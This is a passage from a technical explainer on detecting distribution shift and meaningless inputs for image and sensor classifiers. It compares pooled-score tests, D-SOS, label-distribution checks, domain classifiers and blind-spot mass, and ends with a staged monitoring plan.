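How a system pools scores can matter as much as which scores it uses. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compared two ways of pooling the same score, the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. The simpler way uses a t-test to compare the window's average entropy with the reference average.

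Their own method sets ten thresholds on reference data, ranging from one that accepts about 10% of ordinary inputs to one that accepts about 90%. It then measures how many inputs in the window pass each threshold and averages the shortfalls. The AUROCs in the table compare shifted windows with unshifted ones. They are averages over noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two collections of unusual photographs, all with ResNet-50:

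| Method | 10 inputs | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ten thresholds on entropy | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Softmax test | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The difference was greatest on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that are all foreign to an ImageNet classifier. The threshold that normally accepts about 90% of pictures accepted at least that share of these, so a single-input detector using it would have rejected no more than usual. The acceptance rate fell furthest below normal at the threshold that normally accepts 40%. The foreign pictures evidently drew neither very low nor very high confidence, so the average barely changed. With windows of 50 to 500 pictures, the average entropy did about as well as guessing on this collection, while the ten thresholds had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

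The method also stores only ten thresholds and their expected acceptance rates. With a million reference inputs, it took half a millisecond per window, compared with 95 seconds for the softmax test. But it detects a shift only when confidence falls, so it would miss the stream of 5s.

Pooling single-input scores with a t-test can be effective on large windows, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective solution. With the two other classifiers they tried, the t-test reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 on windows of 500 inputs, close to the softmax test's 0.95 and 0.96. All these figures come from only 15 random splits of the data, which probably explains why the ten thresholds seem to do slightly worse with 100 inputs than with 50.

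### Alarms only for a shift towards outliers

D-SOS is deliberately one-sided. Its null hypothesis, set out in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022), is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. "Worse" means that more inputs have high outlier scores, and users can use any outlier score.

The method compares contamination rates, where C(s) is the share of inputs that score above s. A patent document, *System and method for detecting data drift*, gives the statistic as

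T = ∫ C_new(s) × w(s) × f_ref(s) ds

where f_ref is the density of the reference scores. The weight in the published code, *wauc statistic*, is w(s) = (1 − C(s))². It is close to 1 at thresholds that few inputs exceed and close to 0 at thresholds that nearly all inputs exceed.

T is simpler to calculate if the weight uses the reference contamination rate. For each new input, let a be the share of reference inputs with a lower score. T is then a third of the average of a³ over the new inputs. If nothing has changed, a is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of a³ is 1/4 and T is 1/12, or about 0.083.

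Suppose that a fifth of the stream turns to static that has a higher outlier score than every reference input. Each static image has a = 1, so T rises to 0.8 × 1/12 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.133. If every new input instead had the median outlier score, a would always be 0.5 and T would fall to 0.042. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would easily detect this drastic change in the distribution, but D-SOS would not flag it.

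Whether the absence of an alarm is correct depends on the score. If the score measures how odd a picture looks, T can stay low while the error rate rises, for example when the stream fills with ordinary-looking scrawls halfway between 1 and 7. A score based on the classifier's uncertainty would do better on those scrawls, but might raise an alarm over blurred digits that the classifier still reads correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas' method avoids the problem by measuring errors directly, but it needs labels.

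As with the softmax test, the reference scores have to come from data that the model didn't train on. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the method's software documentation, warns that the test is otherwise invalid.

### When two classes trade places

Pooling can't reveal the hidden changes that Jaziri and colleagues describe, which leave the distribution of scores as it was. Suppose a digit classifier is equally confident about 1s and 7s, and the two trade places:

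| Digit | Share before | Share after | Pictures with a top probability above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 7 | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| All others | 60% | 60% | 80% |

If the rest of the score distribution is also the same for 1s and 7s, the distribution of stored scores doesn't change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the ten thresholds and D-SOS then all fail to detect the shift, however large the window. Adding more detectors doesn't help if they all treat the two digits alike.

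The change shows up in the predicted labels almost at once. In a window of 50 pictures, the classifier should label about 15 as "1" and 5 as "7", but it now labels about 5 as "1" and 15 as "7". The chi-squared statistic is about (15 − 5)²/15 + (5 − 15)²/5 = 26.7, well above the limit of 16.9 for ten classes.

In practice, two classes rarely have exactly the same scores. If 76% of the 7s had a top probability above 0.9 instead of 80%, the trade would lower the overall share by 0.8 percentage points. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a window of about 29,000 inputs to detect a gap that small, so it could in principle detect the change, but far too late.

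If a classifier is equally confident about 1s and 7s but reads 99% of 1s and only 89% of 7s correctly, replacing 1s with 7s in a fifth of the inputs lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. Pooled confidence scores would not reveal this change, so a system that uses them should also test whether the distribution of predicted labels has shifted.

### Which inputs caused the alarm?

Using a shift detector to judge single inputs is harder than the reverse. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov or MMD test returns one p-value for the whole window, not one for each input. Wijaya and colleagues' ranking of the changed properties can guide the collection of new data, but it doesn't identify individual inputs either.

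A domain classifier does score single inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues used one to rank them after an alarm. What the ranking means follows from the mixture formula q = (1 − b)p + bv, where v is the source of the additional inputs. Dividing by p gives

q(x) / p(x) = (1 − b) + b × v(x) / p(x)

An ideal domain classifier ranks inputs by the left-hand side, which rises with v(x)/p(x). If v is a source of foreign inputs, this is the ratio that Li and colleagues say a single-input detector needs but can't estimate from ordinary data alone. The domain classifier can estimate it because the window contains examples from v.

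But the formula is equally valid if v contains only elderly patients. The domain classifier's probabilities help to distinguish the two cases. If it trains on equally large old and new sets, an ideal one gives these probabilities:

| Input | q(x) / p(x) | Probability of "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly patient, after a rise from 50% to 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Younger patient in the same stream | 0.6 | 38% |
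| Ordinary digit in a stream with 1% static | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| Static in that stream | Extremely high | Almost 100% |

The elderly patient and the static each rank first in their own stream. A probability of 58% only means that such patients have become somewhat more common, while a probability near 100% means that the reference data contain almost nothing like the input. Meaningful images from a new scanner could also get a probability near 100%, so somebody has to look at the top-ranked inputs to tell whether they are meaningless.

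The probabilities are also only as reliable as the domain classifier. It can memorise its training inputs and give them extreme values, so only the values for held-out inputs are useful. It also needs enough foreign inputs in its training data to learn what they look like. In the earlier example with 1% static, a window of 200 contains about two static pictures, and both may end up in the held-out half. A window of 20,000 contains about 200, but by the time it fills, it is too late to withhold the answers. The domain classifier could still help to reject later static from the same source.

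### Both kinds of detector on the same photographs

Almansour and Tonguz also ran single-input detectors on their aerial photographs. They trained three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) on one collection and tested them on two others, using only classes that the collections share. On the harder collection, ViT-B/16 was the most accurate, at 91.5%, compared with 84.4% for ResNet-18.

For ResNet-18 and this harder collection, the six single-input detectors did much less well than the best window test, which needed only 16 photographs to detect the shift most of the time:

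| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | Milliseconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.7 |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.7 |
| Largest raw score | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.1 |
| NCI | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.7 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.2 |
| ASH | 0.713 | 84.5% | 1.0 |

The window tests have the advantage of using 16 photographs at once. For scores with an AUROC of 0.773, the calculation used for the 5s puts the average score of a typical shifted window of 16 almost four standard errors too high. Pooling even these weak scores should therefore detect the shift in most windows of 16, although Almansour and Tonguz didn't try it.

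It is also unclear whether a good single-input detector should reject these photographs. They all belong to known classes, and ResNet-18 labels 84% of them correctly, so rejecting them all would discard far more correct labels than wrong ones. A single-input detector may be right to accept most of them, even though an operator would want to know that accuracy had fallen.

Almansour and Tonguz report that the window tests took longer to compute, and that the speed of the same test varied between software libraries. Their timings leave out the wait for the window to fill. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest window, while the slowest single-input detector needs less than 4 milliseconds per photograph. At 30 frames a second, the window fills in about half a second, but 16 consecutive frames contain much less information than 16 separate photographs.

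### Inputs that were always rare

Both kinds of detector can miss inputs that were rare in training and are just as rare in use. The distribution hasn't changed, so there is no shift to detect. A single-input detector may accept these inputs because they belong to the training distribution, even if the training data contained too few of them for the classifier to learn the right answer.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of how common such inputs are. They divide the possible inputs into states, such as combinations of activity and sensor position for a fitness tracker. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ training examples:

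B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x with fewer than τ examples

For τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a state that never occurred in training. The Good-Turing formula estimates it as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of states that occurred exactly once among n examples. If 300 states occur once among 10,000 examples, about 3% of future inputs will be in new states. The effect on accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on the rest

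Suppose B is 3% and the classifier is right 98% of the time on well-covered states but only 60% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is 96.9%, which looks fine on a test set and stays the same after deployment.

Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for τ = 5, both for 1,674 recordings from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. This figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the states. For the hospital data they used the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, which allows so many codes that only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred at least five times. In the sensor data, walking alone had 307 recordings and falling forwards had 122, so the figure reaches 95% only after they split activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. A finer division would move the figure closer to 100% even if the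 classifier stayed the same.

A classifier may still be right about a state it has few examples of. It may recognise walking at an unusual tilt, for example, because it has learned from walking at other tilts. The published figures also estimate each state's probability by its share of the data. This gives states that never occurred a probability of zero, whereas the Good-Turing formula would allow for them.

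The measure is more useful for deciding where to collect data. Pal and colleagues break it down by state and suggest weighting each state by the harm an error would cause, so that a missed fall counts more than a missed walk. They also suggest reducing the number of states, for example by correcting for the sensor's orientation before the data reaches the classifier.

### What a system would run at each stage

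A system that needs protection against both shift and meaningless inputs can combine these tools as follows:

| Stage | What to run | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Accuracy on rare groups, and a count of groups with few examples | Collect more data or narrow the task |
| Each input | Checks for known faults, then a single-input score | Withhold the answer or ask a person |
| Each window | One test on the stored scores and one on the predicted labels | Investigate |
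| After an alarm | A domain classifier to rank the inputs, and a person to inspect the top ones | Repair the source, retrain or do nothing |
| When labels arrive | A test of whether the error rate has risen too far | Correct the classifier or take it out of use |

The two window tests have to split the total allowed false alarm rate, for example 2.5% each for a total of 5%, and the system still has to account for repeated testing.

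The window should include the inputs that the single-input detector rejected. If the system removed them first, the shift test would miss an increase in static, and it could also raise false alarms. Removing the least confident 5% of ordinary inputs creates a gap of 0.05 between the window and an unfiltered reference set, which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% significance level would report as a shift once the window held about 740 inputs.

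Inspecting the top-ranked pictures after an alarm can also improve the single-input detector. If the pictures came from a loose cable, they are real examples of a fault that the developers may not have foreseen, and the classifier can learn to recognise it as an extra class. The inspector has to exclude unusual but legible digits from these examples, or the classifier will learn to reject those too.
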